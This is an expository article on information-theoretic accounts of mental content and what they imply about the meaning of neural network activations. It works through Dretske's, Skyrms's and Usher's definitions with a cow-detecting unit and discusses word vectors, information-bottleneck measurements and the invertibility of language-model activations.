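# Information-theoretic accounts of content and the meaning of neural network activations

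## What would it mean for an activation to have content?

Information-theoretic accounts of content are philosophical theories that explain a state's meaning in terms of the information it carries about something else. Philosophers developed them for thoughts and perceptions. Dennis Stampe's 1977 work revived interest in the idea that a mental state gets its meaning from its causes, and in 1981 Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* recast that idea in terms from the mathematical theory of information (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

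Artificial neural networks give these theories a new application. A network that recognises animals has internal states that vary with what its input photographs show. Researchers routinely describe such states as detecting or representing cows or edges, or verbs in the case of language models. Whether these descriptions are literally true depends on what it takes for a state to mean something. Networks are also unusually good test cases because researchers can read every internal state exactly and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

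### From photograph to activation

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of simple computing units. When the input is a photograph, the input layer holds the brightness of each pixel as a number. Every unit in the next layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function, as *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to published AI models for scientists who do not program, sets out. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b produces

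σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where σ is the nonlinear function. The layer hands its results to the next layer, which does the same with weights of its own, and the last layer gives the output, for instance a score for each possible label.

The layers between a network's input and output are its hidden layers. The list (or vector) of numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input is its activation for that input, and each unit in the layer supplies one number. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding writes h(s) for the activation that input s produces, and h(D) for the pattern of activations, which is the set of all activations that a layer produces over a range of inputs D. The layers upstream of a hidden layer turn s into h(s), and the layers downstream compute the output from h(s) alone.

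The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves the weights using a data set of examples. For each photograph, an algorithm compares the output with the correct label, expresses the error as a single number (the loss), and works out how a small change in each weight and bias would alter the loss. It then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers call this gradient descent. Backpropagation makes it practical by keeping the computation needed for one step proportional to that needed to compute the output, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains. Language models learn in much the same way, except that the correct answers come from the text itself. The model predicts the next word or word fragment, and training reduces the error.

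The loss depends only on the network's output. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should respond to, so researchers have to discover afterwards what it tracks. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built. They also point out that a finished network is a deterministic function, so the same photograph always yields the same activation. The probability that a unit is on when there is a cow in the picture must therefore come from somewhere other than the network's own workings. The obvious candidate is the training distribution, which is the relative frequencies of inputs, and of what they show, in the training data.

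### A unit that responds to cows

Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show a cow, 200 show a horse and 600 show neither. One hidden unit is on, meaning its output exceeds a fixed threshold, for 180 of the cow photographs, 20 of the horse photographs and none of the rest.

| What the photograph shows | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 180 | 20 | 200 |
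| Horse | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Neither | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Most of the photographs that turn the unit on show cows, so a researcher who looked through them would probably label the unit "cow". The table records everything about the unit's behaviour on the training photographs that bears on this label, but it is still unclear whether the label is true.

### Three uses of the word "representation"

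The question is unclear partly because the word "representation" can mean any internal state, a state that carries information, or a state with content.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "representation" to mean an internal state. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces this usage to a 2015 paper in which LeCun and colleagues defined deep learning as representation learning, with each layer turning the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. Harding observes that the word is often just a synonym for "intermediate activation". This is harmless as engineering shorthand, but it makes the claim that a network contains representations true by definition. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) objects that a term used so liberally no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind.

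A state that carries information is a signal, and the state of affairs it carries information about is its source. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke about fire. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several disciplines think about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) treat this as the least demanding concept of representation: the signal must depend statistically on the source, and the dependence must not be spurious. On this view, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Any quantity that varies with the input carries some information about it, so almost every hidden unit in a working network carries information about something. Describing a unit as carrying information means naming a source, such as the presence of a cow, which calling it an "internal state" does not require.

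A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of visual texture. Baker and colleagues note that the statistics don't determine which of these the cell represents. Information of this sort also can't be false. If Colleen has red spots but turns out not to have measles, her spots never meant measles, even if her doctor thought they did. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when she is healthy, and is then false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to separate natural meaning from the kind that thoughts and sentences have. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the same distinction with the example of a liar, who misrepresents the world without conveying false information, in this sense of "information".

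A state has content when it is correct if things are a certain way and incorrect if they are not. The sentence has content in this sense, unlike the spots. A state misrepresents a case when its content is false of that case.

### What the label "cow" commits a researcher to

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work by examining their insides, usually speak of "features" instead of representations. The term blurs a different distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find it standing sometimes for a component of the network, such as a unit or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and keep "content" for what the vehicle represents. Finding the vehicle is one job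 and settling its content is another. A researcher can know exactly which unit to look at in a vision model and still not know whether it represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things, to borrow an example from the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*

In the cow-and-horse network the vehicle is easy to find, but the 20 horse photographs that turn it on make its content harder to settle. If the unit merely carries information, those cases involve no error, since the unit is often on for cows and occasionally on for horses. The label "cow" implies that there is an error, and that at this point in the processing the network has represented a horse as a cow. Had the researcher written "cow or horse" in the notebook, the same 20 photographs would count as successes, with no change to the counts in the table. This is a small instance of what philosophers call the disjunction problem,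 which Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984.

Researchers need to choose between the labels because they look inside networks in large part to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That suggestion may well be wrong, but it can be true only if the model has an internal state with the false content that "waltzes" is a verb in this sentence. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an individual activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt these criteria.

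None of this proves that networks have states with content. Harding allows that representational explanations might all be mistaken, which would leave nothing to describe between the vector arithmetic and the overall mapping from inputs to outputs. But anyone who claims that networks lack content is also relying on an account of what content is.

Conflating the senses has already caused trouble in a current debate. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024 after comparing activations across models. For each model, they measured how similar the activations were for each pair of inputs, then checked how well these similarities agreed between models. The agreement grows as models get bigger and better, even between text models and image models, and the hypothesis is that the models are converging on a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that the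 measurement concerns internal states, while the conclusion concerns content. Two models can arrange their inputs alike even if nothing has settled what either arrangement is about. They add that when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some local agreement remained.

Weaker notions of content might be enough for a working researcher. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain region that responds to faces, and suppose that it responds identically to electrical outlets that look like faces. If information alone determines content, the region represents faces-or-outlets. If we also assume that the region's task is to pick out other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But whether the response counts as a mistake then depends on the choice of task, and Baker and colleagues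 concede that nothing at this level of analysis settles a disagreement about which task is the right one. In an image classifier, the labels supplied by engineers fix a task only for the output. A hidden unit may be doing a smaller job that nobody specified, such as picking out brown hides or horned heads. Someone who only wants to sort photographs by reading off the unit doesn't need to identify that job, because the information the unit carries is enough.

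### Probability, entropy and mutual information

Accounts that try to get content out of information need a way to measure how signal and source go together. The basic one is conditional probability. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

that is, among the cases where B holds, the share in which A holds too. The order matters. Every poodle is a dog, but few dogs are poodles. For the cow-and-horse unit,

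P(cow | on) = 180/200 = 0.9

P(on | cow) = 180/200 = 0.9.

P(cow | on) measures how safely one can infer that a photograph contains a cow when the unit is on, and its denominator is the number of photographs that turn the unit on. P(on | cow) measures how dependably cows turn the unit on, and its denominator is the number of photographs with a cow. Both denominators are 200, but this is a coincidence of the data set and can easily mislead.

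To be informative about an event B, a signal A must change the probability of B. A high P(B | A) is not enough to make A informative, and a low one does not make it useless. In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann gives an example in which B occurs 20% of the time when A does and 20% of the time when A does not. P(B | A) is then 0.2, but learning that A has happened does not change the probability of B.

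Mutual information captures that change over all the possibilities at once. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Let Z be what the photograph shows, with the values cow, horse and neither. The entropy of Z is

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z),

where the sum runs over the values z. It is the average surprise, in bits, at finding out which value Z has. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once one knows h, which can be a whole activation or just the on-off state of one unit. The mutual information is the difference:

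I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

The mutual information I(Z; h) is zero when Z and h are independent and positive otherwise. In Yetman's example, knowing whether there is smoke reduces one's uncertainty about whether there is fire. Because I(Z; h) always equals I(h; Z), fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Meaning is not symmetric in this way, since the word "cow" means cows but cows do not mean the word "cow".

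Mutual information also does not depend on which state of the unit goes with which kind of photograph. If we swap "on" and "off" throughout the table, so that the unit is now off for most cows, I(Z; h) stays exactly the same. It measures the amount of information but does not specify what the information is. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it.

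Deriving a signal's content from the amount of information it carries requires a further principle, and philosophers have offered two main kinds. On the conditional-probability account, a signal's informational content depends on the probability of source states given the signal. Stegmann reports that Dretske set this probability at one and that several of his successors allow it to be lower. On the counterfactual account, a signal carries the information that p if it would not have occurred had p been false.

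## What content does an activation have if content is a matter of conditional probability?

Dretske's requirement that the probability be one comes with a second condition. For a signal r and a source s, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition of 1981, which in symbols comes to this:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

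The letter k stands for background knowledge, which is what the receiver already knows about the source. A hidden unit has no obvious receiver with such knowledge, so it is simplest to leave k empty for now and take the probabilities from the table of 1,000 photographs. The prior probability must be below 1, which excludes facts that were already certain. For example, every input here is a photograph, so the unit's being on does not carry the information that the input is a photograph.

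The label "cow" fails this test because P(cow | on) is only 0.9. "Cow or horse" passes because all 200 photographs that turn the unit on show one or the other, and the prior probability of "cow or horse" is 0.4. For the off state, the best candidate is "there is no cow", but this is true of only 780 of the 800 photographs that leave the unit off, which gives a probability of 0.975 instead of the required 1. On Dretske's definition, then, the unit's being off carries no information about which of the three kinds of photograph the unit was shown.

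### Why the probability has to be 1

A threshold of 0.9 would let the researcher keep the label "cow". One of Dretske's objections to such a threshold is that a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he finds unacceptable. Suppose that 180 of the 200 photographs that turn the unit on show outdoor scenes. The unit's being on would then carry the information that there is a cow, and also the information that the scene is outdoors. But if the 20 indoor photographs all show cows, only 160 of the 200 show a cow outdoors. That proportion is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the unit would not carry the information that there is a cow and the scene is outdoors.

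Another answer rests on what Dretske calls the Xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The principle matters for networks because each layer receives input only from the previous layer. Suppose a unit in the next layer is also on for 200 photographs, and 180 of these are among the 200 that turn the original unit on. The conditional probability is 0.9 at both links, yet as few as 160 of the later unit's 200 photographs may show a cow, which is a probability of 0.8. After five such links the probability could be down to 0.5, although every link met the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the probability stays at 1 across any number of links.

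Dretske also thinks any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would separate information from knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know that it is red merely from knowing what was in the bag, so he sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is red.

These are good arguments against a lower threshold. They are much weaker against replacing thresholds with degrees, since a degree of 0.9 for "cow" is consistent with 0.8 for "cow outdoors". The link to knowledge matters to Dretske because he wants to define knowledge as belief caused by information, but a researcher who wants to explain why a network mislabels horses may not need it.

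Very few signals satisfy the strict definition. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the stringency problem and gives the example of a doorbell in a street where children ring and run away, so that the bell never makes it certain that there is a visitor. Dretske replies that we always assess a signal against conditions we treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could go soft, for example, but engineers ignore that possibility when they work out what the needle indicates.

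The defence would also work for the cow unit, perhaps too easily. If all 20 horses that turn the unit on were standing in thick fog, someone could treat clear air as a channel condition and drop those photographs from the count. P(cow | on) would rise to 1 and the label "cow" would pass. Chater (1989) presses this kind of objection in *Information and Information Processing*. Chater argues that the information a signal carries is always relative to an idealisation, a choice of what to hold fixed and what to let vary, and that Dretske failed to recognise this. Dretske admits that the choice has a pragmatic element, but regards it as harmless because our ordinary talk of knowledge has the same element.

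Dretske also requires the probability of 1 to reflect a lawful dependence. If my phone rings whenever a stranger across town dials a number, but only by coincidence, it carries no information about the stranger's dialling. The unit therefore passes the test for "cow or horse" only provisionally. The table shows that nothing else in this collection of photographs turned the unit on, but it doesn't show whether anything else could. If a brown sofa of the right shape could also turn it on, the unit would not carry the information that a cow or horse is present.

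### Choosing one content from the nest

Even when a signal passes the test, it carries many pieces of information at once. A ringing sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing also carries the information that someone or something is pressing the button. Likewise, if the unit's being on carries the information that the photograph shows a cow or a horse, it also carries the information that the photograph shows a mammal, an animal and something other than a teapot. Dretske says these further pieces of information are nested in the more specific one. By the definition in Cohen's *Information and Content*, the information that p is nested in the information that q when q carries the information that p.

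One can believe that the bell is ringing and have no view about the button, so Dretske counts only the outermost shell of the nested information as semantic content. A signal has the semantic content that p when it carries the information that p and p is not nested in any other information that it carries. This resembles the distinction between digital and analog form in Dretske's *Sensation and Perception* (1981), a chapter of the same book. A signal carries a fact in digital form when it carries nothing more specific about the source, and in analog form when it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form because it also shows how much coffee there is and what colour the cup is.

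One of Dretske's examples closely resembles a hidden unit. A speedometer registers a car's speed as one of 100 equally likely values, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and so carries about 6.65 bits of information about it. A converter then sounds one of four tones, depending on the range the speed falls in. The third tone sounds for any speed from 25 to 49, which cuts 100 possibilities to 25 and so carries 2 bits. The tone loses the difference between 32 and 43, and Dretske argues that this loss is what makes it a classification. The cow unit classifies photographs in a similar way. When it is on, the probability of "cow or horse" rises from 0.4 to 1, so it carries log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits, and discards nearly everything else in the picture.

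If the candidates are cow, horse, neither and their combinations, the outermost shell for the on state is "cow or horse". But Dretske's definition does not limit the candidates to these. The unit is a fixed function of the pixels, so there is a definite set A of images that turn it on. Given that the unit is on, the probability that the image belongs to A is exactly 1 as a matter of mathematics, so the on state carries the information that the image is in A. All other information it carries about the photograph is nested in that fact. Applied literally, Dretske's rule therefore gives the unit the content "this image is in A", which only redescribes what the unit does.

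Dretske's notion of primary representation picks out a single item in a causal chain as what a state represents. As Winning and Bechtel (2016) explain in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, a state gives primary representation to property B, relative to property G, if its representation of G depends on the informational link between B and G but its representation of B does not. In a network, this again seems to favour the pixels over the animal. The unit carries information about cows only because certain pixel patterns do, and it would respond to those patterns in the same way if they had nothing to do with cows.

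Cohen finds another gap in the rule. Suppose two properties necessarily go together, like being a rabbit and being a collection of undetached rabbit parts. Each is then nested in the other, so neither is outermost, and under the rule as written, neither can be the content of any signal. Dretske was willing to say that a signal could not have one such content without the other. Cohen replies that by Dretske's own definition it could not have either, and that its content would at best be their disjunction.

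The whole activation is an even more awkward case than the single unit. It consists of many units, each giving a number to several decimal places, so probably no two of the 1,000 photographs produce exactly the same activation. If so, each activation picks out one photograph, and everything true of that photograph, including the breed of the cow and the weather, has a probability of 1 given the activation. The outermost shell is then "it is this photograph", which is content of a sort, but no one would offer it as an interpretation of the activation.

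### Measuring how far the probabilities move

Brian Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* keeps Dretske's starting point and drops the threshold. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, explains the proposal with monkeys' alarm calls. For each possible state of the world, such as a nearby eagle or a nearby leopard, take the probability of that state given the call, divide it by the probability of the state in general, and take the logarithm:

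log₂[P(s | r) / P(s)].

The result is positive if the call makes the state more probable, negative if it makes the state less probable and zero if it makes no difference. If the call never occurs in that state, the result counts as −∞. Skyrms identifies the call's informational content with the list of these numbers, one for each state. For the cow-and-horse unit, the numbers are as follows.

| State of the unit | Photograph shows | Probability overall | Probability given the unit's state | log₂ of the ratio |
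|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Cow | 0.2 | 0.9 | +2.17 |
| On | Horse | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 |
| On | Neither | 0.6 | 0 | −∞ |
| Off | Cow | 0.2 | 0.025 | −3 |
| Off | Horse | 0.2 | 0.225 | +0.17 |
| Off | Neither | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.32 |

So the content of "on" is the vector ⟨+2.17, −1, −∞⟩ and the content of "off" is ⟨−3, +0.17, +0.32⟩. The off state had no content on Dretske's definition, but it does here. Its largest component is the −3, which means that "off" makes a cow much less likely.

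If we weight each of the six numbers by how often its combination occurs and add them up, we get the mutual information between the unit and the kind of photograph, which is 0.53 bits. (The combination of "on" and "neither" never occurs and adds nothing.) Swapping "on" and "off" would exchange the two vectors but leave this average unchanged, so the vectors preserve which state has which content and the average does not. Dretske complained that one can average amounts of information but not contents, since there is no average of the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. Skyrms's vectors meet that complaint because they keep the numbers separate.

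Skyrms turns the list of numbers into a claim by taking the disjunction of all the states whose entry is not −∞. For the on state this gives "cow or horse", as on Dretske's account. For the off state it gives "cow or horse or neither", which excludes no possibility and so is not a claim. Birch shows that content derived this way can never be false, so turning on for a horse still does not count as an error.

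The step from numbers to propositions is also fragile. If one photograph of a sofa, out of the 600 that show neither animal, turns the unit on, the vector for "on" becomes ⟨+2.16, −1.01, −6.9⟩. The entries for cow and horse have hardly changed, and "on" is still strong evidence against "neither". But no entry is now −∞, so "on" no longer has the propositional content "cow or horse", or any other. Real units are seldom completely silent on everything outside a tidy category, so most of them would have no propositional content by this rule. A later paper, *Propositional Content in Signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2018), describes propositional content as emerging when signalling settles into a pattern.

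One could also treat the vector itself as the content. Isaac's *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (2018) identifies what an event means, in the sense in which smoke means fire, with the list of log ratios. The list has an entry for every event with a probability, so the vector for smoke has high values for fire, danger and low visibility. The unit's vector would likewise have entries for grass, fences and daylight, and for other units in the same layer. On this view, the unit means neither "cow" nor "cow or horse", because its meaning is the whole vector. Researchers can then measure how similar two units are in meaning by how close their vectors are, and units whose vectors are very close are near-synonyms.

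Each individual entry is symmetric. The on state raises the probability of a cow by the same factor, 4.5, as a cow raises the probability of the on state. Meaning is not symmetric, which seems to be a problem for the account. Isaac answers that the on state means a change in the probabilities rather than the cow, and that this change does not in turn mean the on state.

Isaac also points out that these vectors do not combine by any general rule, which matters for activations because they are made up of many units. Suppose a second unit has the same counts as the cow unit, and hence the same vectors. If the two units respond to the same photographs, then learning that both are on adds nothing to learning that one is, and the entry for horse stays at −1. But if the 20 horses that turn on the second unit are different from the 20 that turn on the first, every photograph that turns on both shows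 a cow. The entry for horse then drops to −∞, the entry for cow rises to +2.32, and "cow" passes even Dretske's test. Nobody could tell from the two units' vectors which case holds. A researcher who labels units one at a time could therefore miss that two units together qualify for the label "cow" when neither does alone.

Scarantino accepts the log ratio as a measure but argues that it captures only half of a signal's content. He draws on Rudolf Carnap's distinction between evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable and evidence that leaves it highly probable. On his account, a signal carries incremental information about a state if it changes that state's probability at all, relative to some background data. Its overall support for the state is the state's resulting probability. The signal's content consists of both the incremental information and the overall support, for every state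 at the source. Dretske's definition did not separate the two, since it required the signal to raise the state's probability to 1.

The off state shows why the distinction matters. Its entry for horse is positive, so the unit being off is weak evidence for a horse. But the probability of a horse rises only from 0.2 to 0.225, and anyone who guessed "horse" whenever the unit was off would be wrong more than three times out of four. On Scarantino's account, the on state raises "cow" by 2.17 bits, to a probability of 0.9, and lowers "horse" by 1 bit, to 0.1. This describes the table fully and accurately, but it includes no claim that the photograph shows a cow, so it is still true when the photograph shows a horse.

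### Naming the closest match

Some accounts do deliver a single name. They give up any fixed threshold, for the reason Dretske gave: Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, note that any figure below 1 would seem arbitrary. What counts is which candidate does best. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, report that Chris Eliasmith identifies the content of a neural response with whatever has the highest statistical dependence with it, among the things causally related to it and across all stimulus conditions. Marius Usher's version, from 2001, has a precise form. An internal state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every other source state Sⱼ and every other internal state Rⱼ,

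P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

In words, nothing else sets off the internal state as dependably as Sᵢ does, and no other internal state is as good a sign of Sᵢ. The unit turns on for 90% of cows, 10% of horses and nothing else. The probability that a photograph shows a cow is 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.025 when it is off. So "on" represents cows. All photographs with neither animal leave the unit off, compared with 90% of horses and 10% of cows, so "off" represents photographs with neither animal, and no state of the unit represents horses.

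On Usher's account, the unit's content is therefore the label that the researcher wrote down, and the 20 horse photographs count as mistakes. *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk, 2024) defends the related view that a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. If we treat each candidate as a yes-or-no question about the photograph, the unit shares 0.49 bits with "Is there a cow?" and 0.32 bits with "Is there a cow or a horse?". Dretske's definition ranks these two the other way round, so the same 1,000 photographs support different contents depending on whether we define content as what the signal guarantees or as what it tracks best.

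The result "cow" depends on the list of candidates, however. Suppose half the cows are brown, and the unit is on for all 100 of the brown ones but only 80 of the others. If "brown cow" is added to the list, it matches the unit better than "cow" does, because brown cows turn the unit on every time. The set A of images that turn the unit on, which was the outermost shell on Dretske's account, is the closest match of all, because it matches the unit perfectly by definition.

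Defenders of these accounts need a principled way to exclude such candidates. Artiga and Sebastián describe a proposal by Robert Rupert that limits the candidates to natural kinds, such as species, and selects the kind whose members are most efficient at producing the state. That would exclude A, and presumably brown cows. Heemskerk narrows the list using the function that the state serves in a larger system. Either restriction may be reasonable, but each adds something to the probabilities, which on their own do not favour cows over A.

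Activity in a network's earlier layers is another rival candidate for what an activation represents. Sebastián and Artiga describe a brain state that responds to red moving objects and is produced via an earlier state that responds to motion. The later state will usually correlate at least as well with the earlier one as with the objects, so Usher's account may imply that it represents the earlier state instead. In a network, such a correlation is guaranteed because each hidden layer is computed entirely from the layer before it. For any unit, some set of activations in the preceding layer matches it perfectly. Eliasmith's requirement of a causal link does not rule out the preceding layer, since that layer is the unit's immediate cause.

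### Word vectors that encode the ratios

All these numbers come from counting photographs, but in one well-understood case numbers of this kind also appear inside the network, at least approximately. Skip-gram, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, is a network with a single hidden layer. Its input is a word, and the hidden layer's activation for that word is the word's vector. The network learns to predict which other words are likely to occur nearby in a large body of text. In the most widely used version, the training program gives the network genuine pairs of a word and a neighbour. For each genuine pair it also gives m fake pairs, whose neighbours it picks at random according to how common each word is. Every possible neighbour has a vector too, and the score for a pair is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

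Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, that the best possible score for a word w and a neighbour c is

w · c = log[P(c | w) / P(c)] − log m.

The log ratio is called the pointwise mutual information of the two words. Apart from the base of the logarithm, it is the same quantity as an entry in Skyrms's vector. It appears here because the loss is lowest when each score equals the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. Suppose that "milk" makes up 1 in 1,000 of all neighbouring words but 1 in 100 of the neighbours of "cow", and that m is 5. Then "milk" appears in 10 of every 1,000 genuine pairs with "cow" and in 5 of the 5,000 fake pairs that go with them. The odds that a pairing of "cow" with "milk" is genuine are therefore 10 to 5, so the best score is log 2, which equals the pointwise mutual information, log 10, minus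 log m, log 5. The trained vectors factor the table of all scores, which has a row for each word and a column for each neighbour, into two smaller tables.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every pair's score to take its best value independently of the rest. Vectors with a few hundred entries are too short for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so training fits common pairs better than rare ones. The program also has to pick its fakes in proportion to the words' actual frequencies, but the standard software flattens those frequencies somewhat, which changes P(c) in the formula. For two words that never occur together, the log ratio is −∞, which no dot product of finite vectors can equal.

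Within those limits, the activation for "cow", taken together with the neighbours' vectors, yields a row of log ratios for "cow", all shifted by the same constant. Isaac draws on work by John Bullinaria and a different Levy, who computed such rows directly by counting words and tested them against other ways of recording the counts. The tests included synonym questions from an English examination for foreign students. Log ratios with every negative entry replaced by zero did best. Unmodified log ratios did worst, because large negative entries, which can result from having too little text, pushed similar words apart. Isaac takes these results as practical support for treating the vectors as contents, but they support a modified version of the vectors, since the unmodified log ratios are the ones that match the theory exactly.

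In either case the entries are for other words. A high value for "milk" in the row for "cow" means that the two words tend to occur together in the text, and Isaac says explicitly that words convey this about each other and not about the world. By contrast, the entries for the photograph unit concerned cows and horses because someone had sorted the photographs by what they show.

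## How much information does an activation carry, and can it be measured?

The cow unit has only two states, so it can carry at most one bit. A real activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of finely graded numbers. For most networks, measuring how much information it carries by calculating its mutual information with the input gives a number unrelated to what the network has learned.

Write X for the input and h for its activation. Because a finished network is deterministic, the input settles the activation and H(h | X) is zero. It follows that

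I(X; h) = H(h) − H(h | X) = H(h).

The information the activation carries about the input therefore equals the activation's entropy. If the 1,000 photographs are equally likely and no two of them share an activation, this is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. It would have been the same before training, when the weights were arbitrary, and would be the same in a network trained to recognise fog.

If brightness can take any value in a continuous range, the result is even less helpful, because the mutual information is infinite. Picking out one exact image takes infinitely many bits, and the activation generally does pick it out. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that both results hold for almost all choices of weights when the nonlinear function is continuous and strictly increasing. Such a network can preserve every detail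 of the input in minute variations of the activation, even if the layer has fewer units than the one before it. But the popular nonlinear function ReLU outputs zero for every negative total, which can erase differences between inputs, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that the mutual information is then finite in some cases.

### Binning, noise and the information bottleneck

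These results undermined the evidence for a prominent theory of why deep learning works. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a network trains in two phases. Its hidden layers first gain information about the correct label, then shed irrelevant information about the input. This second phase, compression, was supposed to explain why trained networks do well on new examples. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported seeing both phases. But in a network like theirs, the true mutual information between a hidden layer and the input stays constant during training, so the compression they reported cannot have been a drop in that information.

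They had obtained changing values by sorting each unit's output into bins. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, for instance, outputs of 0.51 and 0.52 count as the same. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower bins, and the curve converged on 12 bits, the entropy of the 4,096 equally likely inputs. They also showed that the coarser bins had been tracking a real effect, clustering, in which the activations for inputs of the same class move closer together during training until many of them share a bin.

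Another way to get a finite value is to add a little random noise to every hidden unit. The mutual information then reflects how many activations remain distinguishable despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 did not change the average number of errors on handwritten digits, so their noisy networks were realistic stand-ins for ordinary ones. In some of these networks the mutual information fell during training, and it followed the clustering of activations whether it fell or not. The evidence linking this fall to performance on new examples is weaker. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that networks with ReLU showed no compression phase and still performed well.

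In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoid both bins and noise by studying networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. Mutual information is then finite, but it is still hard to estimate, because a layer of d units has 2ᵈ possible activations. With 10,000 test images, the estimates are reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. In much larger layers, every image produces a different activation, so the estimate is log₂ 10,000 bits regardless of the true value. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks and measured only layers small enough for reliable estimates. Compression was common, but it was not consistently associated with better performance on new examples.

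In one of their networks, trained on handwritten digits, the entropy of the hidden layer ended up only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which suggests that nearly all the images had collapsed onto ten activations, one per digit. The activation for sevens would then come close to having the content "this is a seven" on Dretske's definition, since it has lost almost all other information about the image.

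Language models also appear to compress when their activations are measured at a suitable resolution. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) rescale every activation to the same length, so that only its direction counts. They then assign it by degrees to a set of randomly chosen directions, which act as bins with soft edges. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model, the measured information about the input first rose and then slowly fell. The model came close to keeping only the information that helps predict the text that follows.

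### A language model's activation identifies its prompt

At full resolution, however, a language model loses nothing about its prompt. These models split text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and each layer produces one activation per token. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's activation for the last token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that any two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same last-token activation. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual type of language model, if their weights start at random values and training takes a finite number of steps.

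The proof considers the squared distance between the activations for two given prompts. This distance is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. They then show that gradient descent has probability zero of moving randomly drawn starting weights into the set where the distance is zero, so training does not merge the two prompts either.

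They also searched for counterexamples. They compared 100,000 prompts from web pages, encyclopedia articles and computer code, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no pair with the same activation. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. That produced over 343 billion pairs per model, again without a match. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations for all its tokens. It tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, some of them random gibberish, it recovered every token correctly.

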